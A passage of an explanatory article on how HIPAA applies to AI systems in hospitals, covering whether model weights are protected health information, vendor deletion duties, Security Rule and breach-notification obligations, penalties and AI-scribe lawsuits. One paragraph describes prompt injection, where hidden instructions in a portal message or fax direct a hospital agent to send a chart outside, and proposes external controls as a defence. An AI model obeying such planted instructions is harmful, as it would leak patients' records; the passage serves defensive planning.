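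A sensible test is whether someone could plausibly recover information about one person from the model. A score with twelve coefficients normally isn't protected health information, unless one of them describes a condition that only a single patient had. A language model fine-tuned on identifiable notes should be treated as protected health information until someone tests it. If a test shows that the model reproduces a patient's record, the argument from California's law becomes very strong. Nobody can separate the memorised part from the rest, so the hospital would have to protect the whole model file.

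Courts have faced a similar question in copyright law and have also reached different answers. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because the weights did not store the photographs. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics, which simple prompts had reproduced almost word for word. Neither ruling binds OCR, but the Munich case suggests that a judge who sees a model reproduce a patient's note may not be persuaded that its weights are only statistics.

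OCR could still adopt any of the three positions, and how much that matters varies from case to case.

### A model that stays inside the hospital

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on its own discharge summaries and runs it on its own servers. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe a doctor who types "Follow up with cardiology, Dr." in one patient's note and accepts the software's suggestion, which inserts another patient's name and a phone number. The inserted text is PHI about the other patient, whether or not the model's weights are PHI. If the first patient then downloads her chart, the hospital has disclosed the other patient's PHI to her.

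In their other, harder example, a patient has unusual clotting results, and the model drafts a summary with a rare sequence of tests and medicines that may match one earlier patient's treatment. The model could have copied that patient's history or reasonably predicted the sequence from the results. The summary doesn't name the earlier patient, so it is PHI only if someone could reasonably use it to identify him.

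Whether the weights are PHI is disputed, but the hospital loses little by assuming they are. It can keep them on the same protected servers as the records and limit who can copy them. The dispute matters in practice if the hospital belongs to a university and the computer science department asks for a copy. If the weights are PHI and that department is outside the university's health care component, giving it the model is a disclosure that needs its own legal basis.

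### A vendor's model when the contract ends

The vendor must, if feasible, return or destroy any PHI it "still maintains in any form". This duty clearly covers stored notes, prompts, transcripts and fine-tuning files. It also covers embeddings that the vendor can link to patients. It doesn't cover data that the vendor properly de-identified with the hospital's permission, or a model trained only on such data.

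If the vendor fine-tuned a model on identifiable notes for one hospital alone, deletion is usually easy. Many developers leave the original model unchanged and store what fine-tuning added in a small separate file, called an adapter. The vendor can delete the adapter, or give it to the hospital, and keep the original model. Without an adapter, it can delete the fine-tuned copy. A vendor would struggle to argue that either step is infeasible, so the hospital should insist on deletion whether or not the weights count as protected health information. It should also ask about checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training and can easily forget.

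The dispute is about a shared model that a vendor trained on identifiable records from, say, ten hospitals. When one hospital leaves, the vendor can't simply remove the influence of that hospital's records from the model. Retraining on the other nine hospitals' records would work but might be expensive, and machine unlearning isn't guaranteed to work. HIPAA doesn't define how expensive deletion must be before it stops being feasible.

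Even if the vendor proves that deletion is infeasible, the agreement must continue to protect the PHI and limit its use to the purposes that make returning or destroying it infeasible. If the weights are PHI, the vendor could keep the model but would have trouble justifying sales to new customers. It might argue that the other nine hospitals rely on the model for patient care, but that is a better reason to keep serving them than to sell the model to an eleventh. Vendors therefore have a strong interest in having weights treated as statistics rather than PHI.

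A vendor can avoid the problem by splitting the training data into parts from the start, training a separate model on each and combining their predictions, as Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2019. If each hospital's records form one part, the vendor can drop that part's model when the hospital leaves. Each model learns from less data, so accuracy may suffer.

American regulators have ordered companies to destroy models, though under laws other than HIPAA. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete facial recognition models it developed with users' photos. In 2022 it required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data that its weight loss app unlawfully collected from children. OCR does not seem to have issued a similar order under HIPAA. Rather than wait for one, a hospital can specify in its vendor agreement which weights, adapters,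 embeddings and checkpoints the vendor must delete, and set a deadline for written confirmation.

### Published weights

A hospital that publishes PHI without its patients' authorisation breaks the law, but people who download the file generally have no duties under HIPAA. The Privacy Rule defines disclosure to include "provision of access to" information outside the organisation, so if a model's weights contain PHI, a hospital that posts them has disclosed it, even if nobody ever extracts a record.

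It is disputed whether trained models contain protected health information. Under the Hamburg authority's reasoning, publishing a model discloses nothing, while under California's, a single memorised name might be enough to make publication a disclosure. An expert assessing the risk of publication would have to assume that anyone could receive the model, including a relative who has seen an appointment reminder. The expert would be unlikely to approve a model like the one Ronaghi and colleagues trained on identifiable notes, which disclosed sensitive diagnoses to someone who knew only the details in such a reminder. A hospital that wants to publish a model should train it on de-identified notes and still test it.

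A model can also reveal information about a patient without reproducing any record. Tonekaboni and colleagues give the example of a published model trained on tissue slides from breast cancer patients. If a researcher has a slide from a known patient and sees that the model responds to it as it does to its training images, she can infer that the patient had breast cancer. Whether that makes the weights PHI is uncertain, but an expert would have to count it as a risk.

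A second hospital that downloads and runs the published model might hold PHI about patients it has never treated, because HHS's 2025 sentence covers ePHI that a regulated entity maintains, and PHI includes information that a hospital receives from elsewhere. OCR is unlikely to pursue a hospital that had no reason to suspect this, but the hospital should stop using the model if it starts producing strangers' names.

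### A model trained only on Safe Harbor data

Suppose a hospital properly removes the eighteen identifiers from its records and gives the records to an AI company that HIPAA does not cover. The company trains a model on them, and the model combines the records with public information and correctly names a patient. The training was lawful, and the weights are not PHI in the company's hands. The re-identified record would be PHI only if the hospital or its business associate had used the model to identify the patient.

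Tonekaboni and colleagues say that evidence of a model reproducing patient information, or letting someone link records to people, could call into question whether a hospital meets the actual-knowledge condition. They add that how the condition applies to leaks through a model "remains legally uncertain". The company's discovery counts as the hospital's knowledge only if the hospital learns of it, and then it probably affects only later releases.

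The assumption that the training data was de-identified may also be wrong for clinical notes. Software usually misses some identifiers, so a model whose developer says it was trained only on Safe Harbor data may have been trained on notes containing real names. If the model outputs one of those names, the hospital's problem is the failed de-identification, not the model's ability to infer identities. The hospital should check the released notes first, because its own copies are still PHI and it may have disclosed the others unlawfully.

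European law would be stricter. It generally still treats records without direct identifiers as personal data if someone can reasonably link them to a person, so a developer could not assume that its model was outside the law just because the training notes had met HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard.

### A chatbot that guesses a stranger's diagnosis

Suppose a man pastes his neighbour's social media posts into a consumer chatbot and asks what illness she has, and the chatbot correctly suggests multiple sclerosis. HIPAA does not apply, because neither the man nor the chatbot company is a covered entity or working for one. The guess can still harm her, but being correct does not make it PHI.

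The answer is the same if the chatbot learned the diagnosis from hospital records that thieves had posted online. The hospital may have broken the law by failing to secure the records, but HIPAA doesn't protect the information once it is held by a company that HIPAA doesn't bind. Other laws might apply to the company, but they differ. California counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them to create a profile of a consumer, and a single answer to a neighbour's question may not be a profile. Under European law, a statement about an identifiable person's health is personal data even if it is wrong, so the person could ask the company to correct or erase it.

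If the neighbour instead describes her symptoms to an assistant on her hospital's patient portal and the assistant suggests multiple sclerosis, the suggestion is PHI, even if the same model answered the man.

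## Securing the system and responding to a leak

When a patient describes her symptoms to a hospital's AI assistant, the Security Rule requires the hospital to keep that conversation secure. HHS wrote the rule in 2003 without reference to particular technologies, so it covers an AI system's data just as it covers a billing database, but it contains nothing specific about prompts or models. If the information leaks, the Breach Notification Rule determines whom the hospital must tell. A patient who wants compensation has to rely on state law.

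### What the Security Rule requires now

Covered entities and business associates must keep ePHI confidential, prevent unauthorised changes to it, and make sure staff can access it when needed. The eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* labels some of its instructions "required" and others "addressable". An organisation may skip an addressable instruction only if following it would not be reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances. It must then document why and, where reasonable, adopt an equivalent measure.

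Encryption is addressable, but in its proposal to tighten the rule, HHS (2025) wrote that most software now has encryption built in, so organisations should generally be using it already. A hospital would have trouble justifying an unencrypted store of prompts.

Four duties matter most for AI systems:

- The organisation must carry out an "accurate and thorough" analysis of the risks to all the ePHI it holds, then reduce those risks to a reasonable level.
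- It must limit access to the "persons or software programs" it has authorised, and give each user a unique name or number.
- It must record activity in systems that contain or use ePHI, and regularly review those records.
- Its business associate agreements must require vendors to report security incidents, which include failed attempts to get in.

The other duties depend on the risk analysis, because a hospital can't protect data it doesn't know it has. According to HHS, the analysis of an AI tool must consider the type and amount of ePHI the tool can access, who receives the data, and who receives the output. An AI scribe records whole visits, and the recordings may pass through several companies. Its output goes to the doctor and often to the patient.

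The hospital has to repeat its risk analysis when its technology changes. A vendor can replace the model behind a product without changing anything the doctor sees, so the contract should require the vendor to notify the hospital first.

### Where an AI system keeps patient data

Prompts may be stored in the application's history, in the vendor's server logs, and in the separate service that developers often use to trace errors, which another company may run. Each copy needs protection, and each company that holds one needs a business associate agreement.

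Deleting prompts soon after use reduces what a thief could take, but it also destroys evidence. If a patient complains that the assistant showed her someone else's results, a hospital that has deleted the text can't disprove it. One compromise is to keep a permanent record of who asked about which patient and when, and to keep the full text for a few months with tighter access controls.

A retrieval database holds a second copy of the chart outside the record system that normally controls access, so the hospital has to apply the same permissions to the copy and update it when a doctor corrects the original. If patients use the assistant, the software should restrict every search to the logged-in patient's own records before the model receives anything.

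Fine-tuning files are easy to lose track of because developers export them for a single project. A file of 50,000 discharge summaries may remain on a shared drive for years after the model is finished. The Security Rule requires organisations to remove ePHI from storage media, including the disks of rented computers, before reuse. If the model was trained on identifiable notes, its weights and checkpoints need the same care.

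Hospitals must keep retrievable, exact copies of ePHI. A retrieval index may not need a backup, since the hospital can rebuild it from the charts, but an AI scribe's unfiled drafts may exist nowhere else. Backups also preserve prompts that the hospital has deleted from the live system, so the deletion schedule has to cover backups too. The hospital needs a plan for working without the model, because the Security Rule requires critical processes to continue in an emergency.

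Agents add a different risk because they can act on what they read. An attacker could write a portal message or fax a referral that contains hidden instructions, such as an order to send the patient's chart to an outside address. This is called prompt injection, and no training method reliably prevents models from following such instructions. The hospital therefore has to restrict the agent's actions with controls outside the model. For example, an agent that reads messages from strangers should not be able to send records out of the hospital without a staff member's approval.

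Each agent should also have its own account. If it works under a doctor's login, the audit log will list the charts it opens under her name, and nobody will be able to tell which ones she opened herself. Agents can do harm without leaking anything, for instance by deleting a penicillin allergy from a chart. A hospital can require a clinician to confirm such changes, and it can keep the earlier version of the chart.

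### The 2025 proposal

According to a fact sheet from HHS, the January 2025 proposal would make nearly all the addressable instructions compulsory, including encryption. Organisations would also have to:

- use multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password;
- scan for security weaknesses every six months and hire or assign someone to attack their systems as a test every year;
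- write procedures for restoring certain systems within 72 hours; and
- get written confirmation each year, based on an expert's analysis, that their business associates have the required technical safeguards.

The main addition for AI is a written inventory of technology, including AI software that handles ePHI, and a map of how ePHI moves through the organisation's systems. HHS argues that a proper risk analysis already depends on such an inventory, so a hospital has good reason to make one now. A useful entry would list the model and its version, the vendor and its subcontractors, the records the software can reach, and where its prompts are stored. The inventory will miss chatbots that staff use without permission unless the hospital also checks its network traffic.

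HHS had planned to finish its changes to the HIPAA Security Rule in May 2026. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government's regulatory agenda now lists them as a "long-term action" due in July 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine suspects that HHS will finalise only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones. Even if HHS meets the July date, the proposed timetable would give organisations 240 days to comply, until about March 2028. The 2003 rule applies until then.

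One objection to the proposal is its cost, which HHS estimated at about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four. HHS received nearly 5,000 comments on the proposal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026) describes opposition from a coalition of more than 100 health care organisations led by CHIME, an association of hospital technology executives.

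The EHR Association, which represents vendors of electronic record systems, objects that the proposed HIPAA security rule refers to "authoritative sources" for matters such as password standards without naming them, which leaves organisations to guess (*HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”*, 2026). The association wants HHS to cite a set of federal health care security guides. That would give organisations a definite standard, though the main guides date from 2023.

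The best argument for the proposed rule is the 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, an insurance claims processor. It exposed the data of about 190 million people, the largest health data breach in American history. The attackers got in through a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication, which the rule would require. HHS calculates that the rule would pay for itself if it reduced the number of people affected by breaches by 7% to 16%.

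Both sides have a point, since an annual penetration test is a small expense for a hospital chain but a large one for a two-doctor clinic. HHS could address much of the cost objection by first finalising the requirements for multi-factor authentication, encryption and technology asset inventories.

### When patients may see what a model wrote

Patients' right to copies covers what HIPAA calls the designated record set. This set includes a provider's medical and billing records, a health plan's claims and enrolment records, and any other records that the organisation uses, even in part, to make decisions about individuals.

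A scribe's note that the doctor files in the chart is clearly part of the designated record set. So is a risk score that shapes someone's care, wherever the hospital stores it. If a doctor refuses a prescription because a model estimated a 27% chance of opioid misuse, the patient can ask for that score even if it exists only in the vendor's database. If the hospital tested the model in the background and nobody acted on its scores, those scores are probably outside the set, unless the software filed them in the chart.

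Saved conversations are harder to classify. If a doctor asked an assistant which drug to choose and followed its answer, the saved answer seems to meet the test, though HHS has issued no guidance on these logs. It is also unclear whether the audio of a visit counts as a medical record if the vendor keeps it only until the doctor signs the note.

The right of access doesn't include an explanation. Under HHS's guidance, organisations don't have to create analyses that don't already exist, so the patient may receive the 27% figure without learning what produced it. She can still ask the hospital to correct an error in the records behind it.

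A hospital needs to be able to find outputs by patient, because from July 2027 it will normally have 15 days to provide them. OCR enforces the current 30-day deadline, and in August 2026 it settled with Azul Vision, a California eye care provider, for failing to provide records in time. The settlement was the 55th action in its campaign on access (HHS, 2026).

### When a disclosure counts as a breach

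A breach is an acquisition, access, use or disclosure of PHI that the Privacy Rule doesn't permit and that compromises the information's security or privacy. Under the eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, organisations must presume that any impermissible disclosure is a breach. They can overcome the presumption by showing a low probability that anyone compromised the PHI, based on at least four factors:

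1. what information was involved, including the types of identifier and the likelihood of re-identification;
2. who used or received it;
3. whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it; and
4. how far the organisation has reduced the risk.

Three kinds of event don't count as breaches. The first is an honest mistake by a member of staff acting within their authority, such as opening the wrong chart. The second is an accidental disclosure between two people at the same organisation who are both authorised to see PHI. The third is a disclosure to someone who the organisation believes in good faith could not have retained the information. The first two exceptions don't apply if someone then misuses the information.

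The notification requirement also applies only to "unsecured" PHI. If a thief steals a hospital backup drive encrypted to the standards HHS names but doesn't have the key, the hospital does not have to notify anyone. Encryption helps much less when an AI system itself discloses the data, because the software has to decrypt a record before the model can use it.

### An assistant that shows the wrong patient's record

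Suppose that on 2 March 2027 a patient, Walter Dunn, asks his hospital's portal assistant about his blood test. It replies with the name, Social Security number and hepatitis C diagnosis of another patient, Grace Osei. Dunn phones the hospital, and a clerk takes a message. The privacy officer reads the message on 9 March and has the assistant switched off.

The hospital should first check whether the details are real, because a model can invent a name and number. Here the details match Osei's chart. The hospital had no legal ground to show her diagnosis to Dunn, so the disclosure was impermissible.

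None of the exceptions applies, because Dunn is not on the staff and had time to read and copy the answer. The hospital had encrypted its database, but the assistant displayed the text in readable form.

Under the four factors, the hospital can't show a low probability of compromise, so it has to notify Osei. The Social Security number could be used for identity theft, and the diagnosis is sensitive. Dunn is a stranger with no duty of confidentiality, unlike a doctor at another hospital who receives a misdirected fax. His phone call proves that he saw the information. He agrees to delete his screenshot and signs a promise not to share it, which reduces the risk, but he still knows the diagnosis.

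The hospital must notify Osei without unreasonable delay and within 60 calendar days of discovering the breach. The 60 days began on 2 March because the clerk's knowledge counts as the hospital's. The deadline is therefore 1 May, but waiting until then without a reason would also break the rule. The letter must describe in plain language what happened, what information was involved, what Osei can do to protect herself and what the hospital is doing about it. State law may be stricter. California, for example, gives licensed hospitals 15 business days.

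The hospital then looks for other victims and finds that a software update had removed the filter that limited each search to the logged-in patient's records. According to the logs, the assistant disclosed details of 620 people, 480 of them in Illinois and 140 in Indiana. Because the breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must report it to HHS when it sends the letters. It would also have to tell prominent local media if more than 500 residents of one state were affected, but neither state's total is that high. If the breach had affected fewer than 500 people, the hospital could have recorded it in a log and reported it to HHS by 29 February 2028, 60 days after the end of 2027.

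If a vendor ran the assistant and discovered the fault, it would have up to 60 days to tell the hospital. The hospital's own 60 days would usually start only when it heard from the vendor, so Osei might wait four months. But if the vendor is legally the hospital's agent, the hospital's 60 days start when the vendor discovers the fault. Hospitals can avoid the long wait by requiring notice within a few days in their agreement with the vendor.

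### Records extracted from released weights

Suppose the hospital published a model trained on notes about 40,000 patients, and a year later a researcher emails to say she has extracted the records of twelve of them. The breach rule is written for organisations that can tell what information got out and who received it, but here the hospital knows neither.

The first dispute is whether there was a disclosure at all, though the twelve records would make it hard to argue that the weights are only statistics. The hospital would also struggle to argue that the PHI was "secured" because nobody can read a patient's name in a list of numbers. The exemption for secured PHI covers only the methods HHS has specified, and training a model isn't one of them.

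The 60 days would normally start with the researcher's email, but could start earlier, because a breach counts as discovered once the organisation would have known about it through reasonable diligence. A hospital that published the model without testing it would have a weak case for the later date if a simple test would have found the problem.

Working out whom to notify is harder. The duty covers everyone whose PHI the hospital reasonably believes someone accessed, acquired, used or disclosed, which clearly includes the twelve. The researcher can reduce the risk from her by deleting the records and promising to keep them confidential, but other people have downloaded the same file, and the hospital can't make them delete it. The hospital also carries the burden of proof. It could try to extract records about the other patients and argue that the risk is low for those whose notes never appear.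 Without such tests, notifying all 40,000 is safer.

HHS has no guidance on this situation. A hospital might reasonably decide that sending 40,000 alarming letters would do more harm than good, but it would have to document that decision and be ready to defend it to OCR.

### Penalties and settlements

OCR can impose civil penalties in four tiers, according to how much the organisation was to blame. These are the amounts that HHS set in January 2026:

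| Degree of blame | Penalty per violation | Yearly limit for identical violations |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know and could not reasonably have known | $145 to $73,011 | About $36,500 |
| Reasonable cause | $1,461 to $73,011 | About $146,000 |
| Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,602 to $73,011 | About $365,000 |
| Wilful neglect, not corrected in time | $73,011 to $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 |

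The regulation sets the same yearly limit on penalties for all four tiers, but HHS has applied lower limits to the first three since 2019. The limits apply to each provision separately, and a continuing failure counts as a new violation every day. An organisation that has gone several years without a risk analysis can therefore reach the limit in each of those years. HHS must consider whether the organisation had followed a recognised security framework, according to The HIPAA Guide's *New HIPAA Regulations 2026*.

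OCR usually settles for much less than the maximum penalty, and its most common finding is a missing or inadequate risk analysis. In April 2026 it announced four settlements over ransomware attacks that together affected more than 427,000 people. Sidley's *Risk Analysis in the Crosshairs* (2026) treats them as a preview of the tighter Security Rule. In July, OSF Healthcare in Illinois paid $552,250. It had found ransomware in April 2021 but did not report the breach until October, and HHS faulted OSF for both its late notices and its risk analysis.

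The size of a settlement doesn't always reflect the size of the breach. MMG Fusion, a business associate, paid $10,000 over a breach affecting 15 million people because OCR took its finances into account, according to Physicians Practice (2026). The company also accepted three years of monitoring.

None of OCR's announced settlements seems to involve an AI system. But if a hospital's AI assistant leaks patient data, OCR can still bring its usual case by asking for the hospital's risk analysis and finding that it doesn't mention the assistant. Physicians Practice recommends including generative AI tools such as ChatGPT in the annual risk analysis.

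Patients don't currently receive any of the penalty money. Congress told HHS in 2009 to write a rule within three years for sharing penalties with people harmed by violations. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that HHS now plans to propose one in November 2027.

### Suits under state law

Federal courts have consistently refused to infer a right to sue from HIPAA, but some state courts let patients use its rules to support state-law claims. In 2014 the Connecticut Supreme Court held, in *Byrne v. Avery Center for Obstetrics and Gynecology*, that a patient could sue a clinic for negligence and that HIPAA's rules could help show what reasonable care required.

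Such suits can cost far more than OCR's penalties. In 2023 attackers stole patient files, including sensitive clinical photographs, from Lehigh Valley Health Network in Pennsylvania and posted them online. The network paid $65 million in 2024 to settle the patients' class action. Its settlement with OCR, announced in October 2026, was for $800,000 (Fisher, 2026, *Ransomware Fallout*).

The first prominent suits over AI scribes concern consent to recording. Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital system, in November 2025, alleging that a Sharp clinic used Abridge, an AI scribe, to record his July appointment without asking him. He found out when he read his notes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) reports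 that the complaint also accuses Sharp of falsely documenting that patients had consented. Sharp said it could not comment on pending litigation.

HIPAA would probably not have helped Saucedo even if it let him sue, because a clinic doesn't need a patient's permission to use a scribe for treatment. California law, by contrast, generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording. Paubox, which sells secure email to health care organisations, notes that the state's newer AI laws deal mainly with disclosure and with software that poses as a clinician, so plaintiffs rely on the older California Invasion of Privacy Act and Confidentiality of Medical Information Act.

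Saucedo's complaint cites damages of $5,000 per violation, and the Invasion of Privacy Act does not require him to prove a financial loss. He also wants to represent other patients. If a court certified a class of 10,000 people and found one unlawful recording of each, damages could reach $50 million.

Saucedo avoided the federal standing rules that ended Dinerstein's case against Google by suing in state court. Patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare over the same scribe in federal court in April 2026, according to TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*. They will have to show a concrete injury, but a secret recording of a medical visit is easier to present as one than the risk that someone will re-identify a file.

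A clinic can avoid most of this liability by asking each patient for permission before recording starts and having the doctor record the answer instead of relying on a template. If the patient refuses, the doctor has to be able to turn the scribe off and write the note herself.
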